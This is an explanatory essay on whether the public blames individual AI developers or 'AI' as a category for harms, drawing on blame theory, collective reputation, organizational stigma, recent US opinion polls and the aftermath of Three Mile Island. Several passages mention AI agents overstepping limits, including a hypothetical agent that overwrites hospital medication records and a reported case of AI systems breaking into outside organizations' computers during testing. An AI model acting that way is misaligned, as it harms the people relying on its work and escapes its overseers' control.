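# Category stigma and whether the public blames "AI" or particular companies for harms

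## The question and the terms it needs

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does harm, the public must decide whom to hold responsible and what to think of the companies that had nothing to do with it. Psychologists study how people assign blame. Economists and organizational researchers study how the public judges the uninvolved companies, mostly in older industries such as chemicals and banking, using terms such as spillover and collective reputation. Both bodies of research bear on the claim that the companies that build and train AI models, here called developers, share a reputation and that each therefore has a selfish reason to pay for safety.

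Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent built by Developer A to tidy its patient records. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. One night the agent overwrites several thousand medication histories, the hospital postpones operations, and a patient receives a drug she is allergic to. Developer B sells a competing agent, but it has no contract with the hospital and none of its software ran there.

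Someone who reads about this may assign blame by judging who is responsible for the harm. The reader may also generalize, which means taking the failure of one member of a category, here B's agent, as evidence about the other members, here everyone else's agents. The phrase "people blame AI" can describe either response. It may mean that people hold the program itself responsible, hold a whole industry responsible, or have only become warier of anything sold as AI.

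*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes the steps by which people arrive at blame. A person notices that an event has broken a norm and looks for an individual or group that caused it. Without such an agent, the person may be angry or worried but has nobody to blame. If there is one, the person considers whether it acted on purpose. Blame for a deliberate act depends on the agent's reasons. Blame for an unintended one, like the hospital's loss, depends on whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether it could have. Developer A may well fail on both counts, since it had a duty to test its product and could have blocked mass deletions. Developer B is ruled out at the earlier step of finding a cause, because it didn't cause the loss. People also expect anyone who blames to give grounds specific to the party blamed, and there are none against B. The Stanford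 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have pictured blame as a debit in someone's moral ledger, and the debit for the lost records belongs in A's ledger.

People can generalize from one firm to others without blaming anyone. Firms in one industry make similar things by similar methods, so news about one firm reflects to some degree on the rest, as Barnett and King (2008) point out in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. They mention a scare over contaminated spinach that cut sales of all salad products, including those of firms with clean produce. A shopper who avoided lettuce need not have thought the lettuce grower had done anything wrong.

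Some invented figures show how much A's failure can raise the estimated risk from B's agent without anyone blaming B. A hospital manager thinks it equally likely that AI agents in general are fairly safe, with a 2% chance each year of wrecking a customer's records, and that they are badly understood, with a 10% chance. She therefore puts the risk from B's agent at 6%. Then A's agent fails. That failure was five times as likely under the second view, so she now favours that view by five to one, and her estimate for B rises to about 8.7%. She may be certain throughout that only A is at fault. If she had believed that each developer's safety depends only on its own practices, her estimate for B would have stayed at 6%.

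The two questions thus allow four combinations of answers, each of which a sensible person could hold:

| | Trusts B as much as before | Trusts B less |
|---|---|---|
| **Blames A** | "A was careless. Other developers test properly." | "A was careless, and B builds its agents the same way." |
| **Does not blame A** | "The hospital gave the agent access it should never have had." | "Nobody could have foreseen this, so nobody's agent belongs near medical records." |

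The manager can blame A alone and still trust B less, so a poll that finds the public blaming the company at fault doesn't show whether B has lost her as a customer. A person might also distrust B without blaming A, and research on political scandals has found something close to this. In *How Political Scandals Affect the Electorate*, von Sikorski, Heiss and Matthes (2020) surveyed voters before and just after a major scandal involving a candidate broke late in an election campaign. Trust in other politicians fell among the candidate's supporters who knew most about the scandal, and this fall did not require a worse opinion of the candidate. The parallel is loose, because an opinion of a candidate is not quite a judgment of blame.

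### Who can be blamed

In the hospital case a person could blame any of the following, alone or together:

- the AI system itself, for overwriting the files;
- its user or deployer, meaning the clerk who gave the instruction or the hospital that put the agent to work;
- its developer, A;
- the government, for allowing such a product near patients;
- the AI industry, or the technology as a whole.

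Researchers offer participants different selections from this list, which affects what the research can show. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault, in percentages, among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In one of the four stories, which resembles the hospital's, an AI system deletes a business's data. Over a third of participants (36%) gave the system itself some fault in at least one story. One gave it 65% for the deletion, saying it had checked with nobody, and declined to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35% but added that it could only do what the deployer's settings allowed. When the researchers then ruled out blaming the system, participants often moved part of its share to the user or the victim instead of moving all of it to the deployer.

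When participants must divide blame into percentages that add up to 100, giving more to one target leaves less for the others. Ranking forces a similar trade-off, as in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), where participants ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system by responsibility. Ratings can give a different result. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. People don't seem to treat blame as a fixed total unless the response format requires it.

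Blame for the developer is also hard to isolate. A ranking that combines "developer or deployer" does not separate A from the hospital. Nguyen's team asked only about the deployer, reasoning that two companies can settle by contract how to share liability. That is sensible for a study of juries, but it leaves open which company's reputation suffers. YouGov came closer when it polled the British public after reports that AI systems had broken into outside organizations' computers during testing. In that poll, 56% put most responsibility on the company that "built and deployed" the system, 14% on individual researchers or engineers, 8% on government or regulators, and 7% on the organization whose computers the system had entered. Another 14% did not know.

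Those answers account for 99% of YouGov's sample, and none of them is "the AI industry". The jurors and the people who ranked the parties didn't have that option either, so their answers cannot show how many would have chosen it. It is also unclear what choosing it would mean. On Malle and his colleagues' account, a group can be to blame if it helped cause the harm. For example, developers might have lobbied together against a testing rule that would have caught the fault, in which case B would share real blame. If a person has no such explanation in mind, "I blame the AI industry" is more likely to be a generalization worded as blame.

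### Categories, reputations and what passes between firms

A category is a set of firms or products that an audience treats as the same kind of thing. "AI", "chatbots" and "AI for hospitals" are all categories, and how B fares depends partly on which one people have in mind when they read about A. An audience is a group whose judgment matters to a firm: voters, customers, regulators, investors, insurers or employees. Reputation is an audience's judgment of a firm, built from that firm's record, so a firm can have a good reputation with its customers and a poor one with regulators. Stigma differs from reputation because it can fall on a firm for belonging to a category, whatever the firm's record.

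Spillover is the damage one firm's failure does to firms that had no part in it. In a contrast effect, rivals gain because they look better by comparison. A small German experiment suggests that one event can cause both. Bless and Schwarz (1991), in *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, asked some of 32 students to name politicians involved in a recent scandal, then had all 32 rate politicians' trustworthiness on an 11-point scale. Recalling the scandal cut the average rating from 5.0 to 3.4 among students who first rated politicians in general, but raised it from 4.9 to 5.6 among those who first rated three named politicians who had played no part in the scandal.

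The proposed explanation is that people include the culprits when they judge "politicians in general", which lowers that judgment. When people judge another individual, the culprits instead serve as a low standard that makes that individual look respectable. The experiment is weak evidence by itself, because each group had only eight students and the rise for the named politicians missed the usual threshold of statistical significance. In *Reducing context effects by adding context information*, Bless, Igou and colleagues later found the same two opposite effects, both weaker when people had further examples in mind. In the hospital case, "Do you trust AI companies?" and "Do you trust B?" are therefore separate questions, and A's failure could push the answers in opposite directions.

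B might also gain by picking up A's customers, without anyone thinking better of it. Naumovska and Lavie, in research that Bocconi University summarizes, call this a competition effect and contrast it with the "stigma effect" that an accused firm has on its peers. The stigma effect can come to outweigh the competition effect. *Banks' Reputation Commons* describes a study of brewing in which a prohibition law in one state at first brought more breweries to neighbouring states. Once enough places had banned beer, the legitimacy of the remaining brewers came into doubt and their numbers fell.

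Collective reputation is a group's shared standing, which each member's conduct can raise or lower for all. The economist Jean Tirole first treated the idea formally in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993). In his model, a group's reputation reflects its members' average past behaviour, and it matters only when outsiders see individual conduct imperfectly. Outsiders who saw it perfectly would judge each member on its own record, and if they saw none of it, no member would have an incentive to keep up the group's good name. Barnett and King apply the idea to industries, whose firms they describe as sharing a "reputation commons", like a fishery that every boat can deplete. On their account, there is no commons if observers can judge a firm independently of its rivals.

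They also describe how firms can share a fate without anyone's opinion of them changing. A regulator may apply one rule to a whole industry because one rule is easier to administer, or because the regulator cannot tell careful firms from careless ones. The United States government charged all chemical producers for cleaning up toxic waste dumps because it could not establish which companies had filled them. Developer B could similarly bear the consequences of A's failure even if every official involved thought well of B.

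### The argument in four premises

The argument that developers have a collective reputation to protect can now be put in order:

1. Audiences that matter treat AI developers as one category.
2. A harm traced to one developer lowers the others' standing on balance.
3. Lower standing costs them something.
4. Their safety conduct changes the chance of that loss by enough to repay its cost.

The conclusion is that developers have a collective reputation, which gives them a reason to pay for safety. B has a reason to protect its own reputation even without these premises. If the premises are true, A and B also have a stake in each other's conduct.

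Executives in other industries have held a similar belief about their own. Barnett and King quote the founding chairman of the American nuclear operators' safety institute, who said after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." They also quote a 1985 article that described insurers as ready to paint any business that handled chemicals "with the same brush" after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands in 1984.

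The premises must also hold for the same audience, as the example of those insurers illustrates. If voters lump all developers together but only corporate customers can cost B money, and those customers judge each supplier separately, the argument fails. The second premise includes the words "on balance" because contrast and competition effects might raise B's standing with one audience while it falls with another, and the premise concerns the net result.

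Lower standing might lead to regulation of the whole industry, lost sales and lawsuits. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield mention all three as consequences of unsafe products in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written when they all worked at OpenAI. They weigh these consequences against the costs of safety. A developer has to pay for testing and research, may reach the market later than a less careful rival, and gives up revenue from systems it decides not to build.

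Whether safety is worth the money depends on whose savings are counted. Suppose a disaster would cost each of five developers $1 billion, and B, one of the five, can make it one percentage point less likely by spending $30 million on precautions. B's own expected saving is only $10 million, which alone doesn't justify the spending. The five together would save $50 million, so as a group they should want B to spend it. The fourth premise can therefore be true of developers as a group even when it is false for each individually. Askell and her co-authors call this a collective action problem. They list five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate in solving it: high shared losses (or "shared downside"), trust between developers, large shared gains from cooperation, little to lose if a rival doesn't reciprocate, and little for the rival to gain by not reciprocating.

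## What category stigma is, and whether AI carries it

The hospital example begins with a failure, but some industries face disapproval even when nothing has gone wrong. An arms manufacturer may obey every law, and many people will still refuse to work for it or buy its shares. If people think of AI in the same way, Developer B faces disapproval that Developer A did not cause and that better engineering may not remove.

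In ancient Greece, a stigma was a burn or scar that marked a person as morally inferior and warned others to keep away. The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the word its modern sense in *Stigma* (1963), where he used it for a "deeply discrediting" attribute that makes other people see its bearer as tainted rather than whole. The attribute might be a deformity, a race or religion, or a blemish of character such as a record of dishonesty. Goffman was writing about individuals. The idea that organizations can carry a stigma attracted little attention until the late 1980s, according to Cambridge Judge Business School.

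*A General Theory of Organizational Stigma* (Devers, Dewett and colleagues, 2009) defines organizational stigma as a label that leads a particular group of people to see in an organization "a fundamental, deep-seated flaw that deindividuates and discredits" it. People deindividuate a company when they see it as an example of a disliked type instead of as a distinct company.

Devers and her co-authors describe how such a label takes hold. Someone sees an organization do something that offends deeply held norms. If the offence is severe, or the organization could have avoided it, that person may decide that it reflects values opposed to their own rather than a lapse. The person then labels the organization as one of a bad kind, dwells on its faults, denies it any merits and reinterprets its past in the worst light. This remains one person's opinion unless others in the group adopt the label.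 If they do, they distance themselves from the organization and begin to punish it socially and economically. The paper draws its theory largely from research on individuals and does not test it on companies.

Two of their observations matter for AI. First, an organization can be stigmatized by one audience but not another. Labour activists called Wal-Mart evil while many of its customers and the analysts who followed its shares admired it. Second, a company, unlike a person, can get rid of the part of itself that causes the stigma. Lehman Brothers and Capital One closed their subprime lending units when risky home loans became a scandal. A software company could do the same with a small AI division, but a developer that sells only AI could not.

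### How stigma differs from a bad reputation

According to Devers and her co-authors, people use a firm's reputation to judge its quality when better information is missing or too expensive. A reputation, good or bad, sets a firm apart from others, whereas a stigma lumps it together with them. Stigma also involves strong feelings, usually disgust, fear or repulsion, while reputation may involve little feeling.

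The hospital manager in the earlier example trusted B less after A's agent failed, but she was reasoning from evidence, and three years of clean results from B would restore some of her trust. If she instead believed that no machine should ever touch a patient's record, B's results would not change her mind, because her objection would not depend on how well B performed. The first attitude is distrust of B's product, and the second is something close to stigma. A pollster who asked her whether AI does more harm than good might record the same answer in both cases.

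*Against all odds* (Hudson, 2008) makes a related distinction between event stigma and core stigma. Event stigma follows a particular failure, such as a bankruptcy or a hospital's loss of records, and an organization can recover from it. Core stigma attaches to what an organization routinely does, and the organization cannot recover from it. The paper also notes that organizations with a core stigma often survive for a long time, which earlier research had tended to overlook. Several common complaints about AI companies fit neither type neatly. Heavy electricity use, for instance, is part of a developer's daily business, as in core stigma, but a developer could in principle reduce it or pay for new supply.

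### What researchers learned from arms makers

Much of the statistical work on stigmatized categories concerns the arms industry, where many firms share a contested business but differ in what else they do. Vergne (2012), in *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations*, used qualitative and quantitative methods to study why some arms producers around the world attracted more disapproval than others between 1996 and 2007. Disapproval here means negative judgments about a firm that people expressed publicly.

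Vergne found that belonging to the stigmatized category did not automatically bring disapproval. Firms that also belonged to other categories received less of it, because their other activities drew some of the audience's attention away from the weapons. Vergne called this "stigma dilution" in a talk on the research, also titled *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations*. For example, a journalist could describe a company that makes both airliners and missiles as an airliner manufacturer. Disapproval also depended on a firm's customers, not just its industries. But firms in several categories received weaker praise too.

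How much a company's other businesses dilute the stigma depends on which categories people have in mind, and Vergne found that the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed this for arms makers. If the pattern holds for AI, a company that also sells search or office software should attract less disapproval for its AI than a company that sells only AI. Researchers can test this prediction with ratings of individual companies. A large accident might weaken the protection that other products provide by making "AI company" the first description that comes to mind.

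Belonging to a stigmatized industry still had consequences for arms makers. Durand and Vergne (2015), in *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries*, found that a firm became more likely to sell arms assets after the media attacked either it or its peers. Arms makers avoid publicizing that they belong to the industry, so selling assets quietly can suit them better than defending themselves in public. *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement*, a study of American nuclear generation, also deals with firms that withdrew from a stigmatized business.

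This research suggests three tests for AI:

- **Membership:** do people mark down a firm or product simply because it belongs to the category?
- **Contact:** does the disapproval rub off on employees, investors and customers?
- **Conduct:** does good behaviour fail to remove it?

### What Americans hold against AI

The recent surveys relevant to these tests are American, and they show that opinion of AI worsened between 2025 and 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, reports that 39% say AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025.

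Much of the gap between 39% and 55% probably comes from differences in the questions. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac reported only the two opposing answers and an 11% share with no opinion, so some people who might have chosen a middle answer had to pick a side. Quinnipiac also asked about daily life, while Gallup asked about society. The rise over time in each pollster's results is therefore better evidence than either percentage.

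Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults about AI's effects over the next ten years and found that 42% expected a negative effect on the country, while 17% expected a positive one. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026. Its online sample was not randomly selected, so its exact percentages deserve a little more caution.

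| Concern | What people answered | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 79% expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years | Gallup |
| Education | 64% expect more harm than good | Quinnipiac University |
| Mental health | 48% expect a negative effect, 17% a positive one | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Electricity and water bills | 38% expect a negative effect, 14% a positive one | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
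| Accidents | 69.5% agree that AI will have harmful unintended outcomes | Eom and colleagues |
| Overstepping limits | 59.4% agree that AI will cross boundaries it should not | Eom and colleagues |
| Loss of human control | 45% to 54% would keep AI out of decisions such as hiring, loans and parole altogether | Rutgers |

CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that large majorities think AI companies promote the technology to gain power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities think the companies also want to advance science and medicine or to make tasks easier. The first two views are close to the conflict of values that Devers and her co-authors say begins stigma. But people who also see decent motives have not dismissed the companies as wholly bad.

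These answers show which harms people foresee, but they are only indirect evidence of why people dislike AI. A person can be sure that AI will eliminate jobs and still welcome it. People also tend to expect AI to harm others more than themselves. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities overall, while 30% of employed respondents were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. Eom and colleagues found that 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, while 24.1% considered it that risky for themselves.

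Most of the items in the table would arise from AI working as its makers intend. For example, a tool that does a clerk's job well threatens the clerk more than one that does it badly. Accidents are the clearest exception, and they are the kind of harm that leads to event stigma. Preventing every accident would not reduce the worry about jobs, which limits what a developer can achieve by spending on safety.

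### Whether people mark AI down for membership alone

An experiment with labels is the cleanest way to test whether AI carries a stigma. A researcher shows everyone the same illustration, tells half of them that AI made it and half that a person did, and asks how much they would pay for it. Only the label differs, so it must account for any difference in price.

Such a difference could have several explanations. Buyers might pay less for the "AI" picture because they suspect flaws they have not spotted, which could be a reasonable guess about quality. They might pay more for a "human-made" picture because they value the hours spent on it, without holding anything against AI. A "no AI" label comes closer to measuring stigma because it specifies only that AI was not used, but a buyer could still prize it out of concern for illustrators' wages. The evidence for stigma would be strongest if people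 still paid less for the AI version after examining it and agreeing that it was just as good.

Quinnipiac similarly controlled for quality by asking people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, and then asking whose reading they would want. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone and 14% on a human alone, while 81% wanted both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, saw the desire for a human second opinion as a sign of low trust in AI. That is fair, but wanting two readers is also ordinary caution, and 84% were willing to have the AI involved. The 14% who wanted only a human seem to have devalued the tool because it was AI, though they may instead have doubted that it was more accurate.

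Eom and colleagues came closest to measuring core stigma. They asked whether it is wrong to create AI regardless of its potential benefits, which excludes the usual reason for accepting a risky technology. About 26% agreed at least somewhat, including 7% who agreed strongly, and 49.5% disagreed. Nearly 36% agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI. So roughly a quarter of Americans, at least when asked in those terms, have an objection that a better product could not address. Agreeing with a survey statement takes much less commitment than boycotting a company.

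Opposition to data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, might seem to be the strongest case of category stigma. In Quinnipiac's poll, Americans opposed an AI data center in their community by 65% to 24%, and the question named no owner. People who would oppose the building no matter who built it appear to be objecting to the category.

Their reasons suggest more local concerns. Quinnipiac let opponents choose one or more of three reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. An aluminium or bottling plant could provoke similar complaints. However, the list did not include dislike of AI itself.

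The question in the Annenberg survey was about "new data centers", without the word AI. In that survey, 49% were opposed, 21% were in favour and 30% were neither. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed, compared with 73% in Quinnipiac's poll. If the label "AI" carried a heavy stigma of its own, the gap would probably be wider. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys used different methods and the people in the Annenberg survey had just answered several questions about AI, so they probably had it in mind.

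### Whether the disapproval spreads by contact

When an organization is strongly stigmatized, people avoid its associates as well as the organization itself. Hudson and Okhuysen (2009), in *Not with a Ten-Foot Pole*, studied how men's bathhouses survive this kind of stigma. The bathhouses stay out of public view and try to limit how much of the stigma passes to those who deal with them, including customers, suppliers and regulators.

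*Managing repugnance* argues that a firm with a core stigma faces higher transaction costs (the costs of finding partners and of making and enforcing agreements with them) because others avoid it. Under most conditions, such a firm responds by bringing more of the work in-house. The article's main case is MindGeek, the company behind Pornhub. In its other case, rivals of the early mail-order retailer Sears, Roebuck used repugnance, including racial prejudice, to try to keep the new competitor out of the market.

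Many people seem willing to deal with AI companies. In the Rutgers survey, 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. Among employed adults, 31% said their job required them to use AI, so their employers are not avoiding it either.

Wide use does not rule out stigma. Bathhouses were stigmatized and still had customers, and some people use AI because their boss demands it. But 68% of adults used AI for personal purposes. Contamination would mean that people thought less of a neighbour for using a chatbot or taking a job at an AI company. A habit can be common and still embarrassing, so figures on use and worry cannot show whether this happens.

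There is one hint that businesses take on some of AI's stigma when they use it. Only 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup, down from 31% in 2025. Rutgers found that 76% want companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers. But these results might equally reflect distrust of the companies themselves, and fear of what they would do with any powerful tool.

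Disapproval does not always drive investors away. *How Common Owners Contain the Costs of Media Disapproval in Controversial Industries* (DesJardine, Sadri Karami and Samei, 2025) examines investors who hold shares in several arms makers at once. When the media criticized one firm for a practice the whole industry shared, these investors bought more of that firm's shares. The proposed reason is that a firm that gives in to criticism implicitly admits that the practice is dirty, which puts pressure on the other firms to stop as well, and investors with money in those firms would rather prevent that. The more such investors bought into a criticized firm, the less it gave in.

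That finding complicates the contact test, because a steady flow of money into a disapproved industry could mean either that investors see no taint or that they have too much at stake in the category to let one member concede.

### Whether good conduct removes it

*An Audience-Based Perspective on Firms' CSR and Stakeholder Disapproval in Stigmatized Contexts* (Sadri, 2023) examined corporate social responsibility (CSR), such as charity and environmental programmes, at 119 American defence companies. CSR reduced disapproval among some of the groups that deal with a firm and increased it among others, depending on the group and the type of CSR. This complicates the expectation that good works do little to change the minds of people who dislike a firm for the category it belongs to.

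An AI developer could meet the same split. If it published a frank account of the dangerous things its model did in testing, a hospital's purchasing manager might find this reassuring, while a campaigner who already believes the company is after power might read it as a confession or as advertising. Averaging their responses could show no effect even if both reacted strongly, in opposite directions.

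Surveys about AI in general don't measure whether a particular developer's conduct earns it credit. They can show whether people warm to AI as it gets better and more familiar, and here the evidence is discouraging for developers. Compared with 2023, fewer Americans told Gallup that AI performs worse than people at driving (down seven points), giving financial advice (down six) and giving medical advice (down five). Yet the share who say it does more harm than good barely changed, from 40% to 39%. These views may be consistent if the effect people fear most is on jobs.

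Experience does not calm people much either. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users are worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans. In Quinnipiac's poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Anger is closer to stigma than worry is, and the share of people who told Rutgers they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in 2026.

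Between those two years, however, Gallup's "more harm than good" share fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 before it climbed back. Hudson holds that organizations do not recover from a core stigma, so opinion that improves by nine points in two years does not look like one. Devers and her co-authors would find the movement less surprising, because they think beliefs about organizations change fairly easily. They cite the stigma of corporate bankruptcy in the United States, which they say had virtually disappeared by the time they wrote. Even on their view, quick swings suggest that most people have not yet made up their minds.

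### Which Americans come close to stigmatizing AI

Most of the American public distrusts AI without stigmatizing it. The best evidence is that people give AI credit in one area while fearing it in another. In the Annenberg survey, only 17% expected AI to be good for the country overall, but 57% expected it to be good for medical research and 16% expected it to be bad. Someone who stigmatizes a target denies it any merit, but these respondents judged each use separately.

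About a quarter of the people Eom and colleagues questioned said that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits. Their view is a better candidate for core stigma, which begins with a moral objection to the activity itself. It is unknown whether they also avoid or punish AI companies, so describing AI as "stigmatized by some audiences" is reasonable but unproven.

Opinion of AI has soured fastest among young adults. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, 47% told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024, and the share with no trust at all in businesses to use it responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year. Their opinion has soured even though many say they know AI well. In Quinnipiac's poll, 64% of Generation Z, those born between 1997 and 2008, said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 29% of baby boomers. Generation Z is also the most pessimistic generation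 about work, with 81% expecting fewer job opportunities. Losing young adults' support is awkward for developers because many of their new employees and customers come from this group.

Democrats and Republicans differ on some questions about AI but barely on others. Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society. In the Annenberg survey, a few months later, more Democrats than Republicans were negative about AI's effect on the country (47% against 35%) and opposed to local data centers (57% against 38%).

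The Rutgers surveys suggest that this split is recent. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, the figures were 44% and 56%, while confidence across the whole public stayed at 46%. The technology was the same for both parties, so something else must have moved them in opposite directions. The change of president in January 2025 is an obvious possible cause, though the surveys do not establish it. Since Democrats lost confidence as Republicans gained it, distrust of AI is unlikely to be deep-seated for most people. The parties remain close on regulation, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting it to be strict.

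## How nuclear power, tobacco and genetically modified crops were judged

Surveys can measure how many people dislike AI today, but not how that dislike might harm a developer over twenty or thirty years. Nuclear power, tobacco and genetically modified (GM) crops have long enough histories to give some idea. In all three industries, companies that had done nothing unusual suffered because of what others did, though in different ways.

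### Three Mile Island and the other utilities

Americans began to organize against nuclear power two decades before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism* (Piazza and Perretti, 2019) describes an early fight at Bodega Bay, a Californian fishing village where the utility Pacific Gas & Electric announced a plant in 1958. Residents first objected that the plant would spoil the area's beauty, and later that it might not be safe. The company gave up in 1964. By the mid-1970s a national movement had formed, and much of its support came from people who feared radiation. The *New York Times* reported 341 anti-nuclear protests between 1960 and 1995.

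On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, and most later studies found no clear effect on health. A presidential commission criticized the company that ran the plant, the reactor's manufacturer and the federal regulator, each of which had some part in the accident. The commission's findings gave no reason to blame a utility in another state with a different reactor and different staff.

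General Public Utilities (GPU), which owned the Three Mile Island plant, cut its dividend and told shareholders six weeks after the accident that it faced bankruptcy without government help. Four years after the accident, the estimated clean-up cost was $975 million (Chen, Linke and Zumwalt, 1983, *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*).

Whether investors also marked down other utilities is harder to establish, because share prices move for many reasons. Economists therefore look for an abnormal return, the part of a share's price change that general market movement does not explain:

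abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is its usual return when the market doesn't move. The nuclear utilities that Chen and his co-authors studied had a β of about 0.35 before the accident. If the market fell by 2% in a week, such a share should have fallen by about 0.7%, ignoring α. If it fell by 3% instead, its abnormal return would be −2.3%.

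Barnett and King cite a 1983 study by Hill and Schneeweis that found that electric utilities as a group lost market value after the accident. In the same year Bowen, Castanias and Daley also found abnormal losses, which were larger for the firms most committed to nuclear power. *Investor perceptions of nuclear power* reports that nuclear utilities lost value relative to non-nuclear ones when the accident happened, and again in the summer of 1980. By then investors had realized that cleaning up after such an accident could cost more than $1 billion and that insurance would not cover all of it. The 1980 fall looks like generalization without blame, since investors had learned about losses that any nuclear utility might face.

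Chen and colleagues disagree. They compared 17 utilities that ran their own reactors with 28 that had no nuclear plants, using 60 weeks of prices on either side of the accident. Neither group's running total of abnormal returns moved far from zero. GPU's total, which can pass 100% because it adds up weekly percentages, reached −121.6% after a year. But this loss was not statistically significant once they accounted for GPU's shares becoming riskier. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* takes the same side and criticizes Bowen and his co-authors' method.

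The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. A sharp fall in the first few days would show up in daily prices but could disappear in a 60-week average. A test that cannot confirm a loss even at GPU, which was warning of bankruptcy, is also unlikely to detect a small loss at another company. Other nuclear utilities probably lost some value, but how much and for how long remains uncertain.

Regulators' response to the Three Mile Island accident hurt other nuclear utilities more clearly, since even those with spotless records faced the same stricter regime. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, point out that the authorities tightened safety rules and delayed certifying newly completed plants. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as the cause of a sudden and permanent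 increase in safety regulation. They add that the state and local commissions that supervise utilities began to disallow more of the plants' operating costs.

Shareholders, customers and taxpayers shared the losses when American utilities cancelled nuclear plants. *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry* reports that utilities cancelled orders for 117 plants between 1972 and 1990. The commissions that set electricity prices decided whether a utility could recover the money through higher bills, and so how much of the loss customers and taxpayers bore.

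The utilities responded to the accident by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979. Its inspectors visit members' plants, and members' chief executives learn how their plants compare with the rest. The institute's founding chairman, whose "hostage" remark comes from a 1994 book by Joseph Rees, also said that an event at any American plant "could and would affect each nuclear plant". He needed the utilities' cooperation, so he had a reason to stress this. But the utilities paid for the institute and opened their plants to its inspectors, which suggests that they believed him.

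### Why some utilities gave up and others did not

Approvals of new reactors had stopped before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident did not end reactor building by itself. The regulator approved none between 1978 and 2000. During the 1980s utilities completed 67 reactors and cancelled 39. In *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement* (2015), Piazza and Perretti examine why utilities in the same unpopular business made opposite choices. Piazza (2016) presents the study with its data and tables in *Firm Behavior and the Emergence of Activism in Stigmatized Industries*.

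The two researchers began with 253 reactors that the regulator had approved. They removed those that utilities had finished before 1970 and those that state governments or courts had stopped. This left 214 reactors whose fate the utilities themselves had decided, and the utilities cancelled about half of them. Three measures mattered most:

- **Stigma intensity** was the share of *New York Times* articles on civilian nuclear power that were negative, over the previous three years. Piazza classified about 5,700 articles by hand as positive, negative or neutral.
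- **Media exposure** was the number of such articles, whatever their tone.
- **Extent of membership** was the share of a utility's generating units that were nuclear. The average was 13%.

They then used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate the probability *P* that a utility would cancel a reactor:

P = exp(xβ) / (1 + exp(xβ))

In this formula *x* stands for everything they knew about the reactor and its circumstances, and β for the weight given to each item. (This β is different from the one in the share-price formula.) Besides the three main measures, they included about twenty others, such as the reactor's size, the price of coal and whether the Three Mile Island accident had already happened.

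A rise of one standard deviation in stigma intensity, a typical-sized change, raised the probability of cancellation by about 13 percentage points on average. A reactor with a 50% chance of cancellation would have faced a 63% chance after such a rise. A one-standard-deviation rise in a utility's nuclear share lowered the probability by about 13 points. Piazza's text calls both figures changes in the odds and in places gives the wrong direction, but the tables support the interpretation given here.

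Heavy news coverage weakened the effect of stigma from about 20 points to 5. In the full model, the weight on stigma is 2.93 − 2.30 × media exposure, where exposure is measured in standard deviations from its average. The weight is 5.23 when exposure is one standard deviation below average and 0.63 when it is one above. Piazza and Perretti suggest that people stop reacting to bad news they have heard many times, so utilities come under less pressure.

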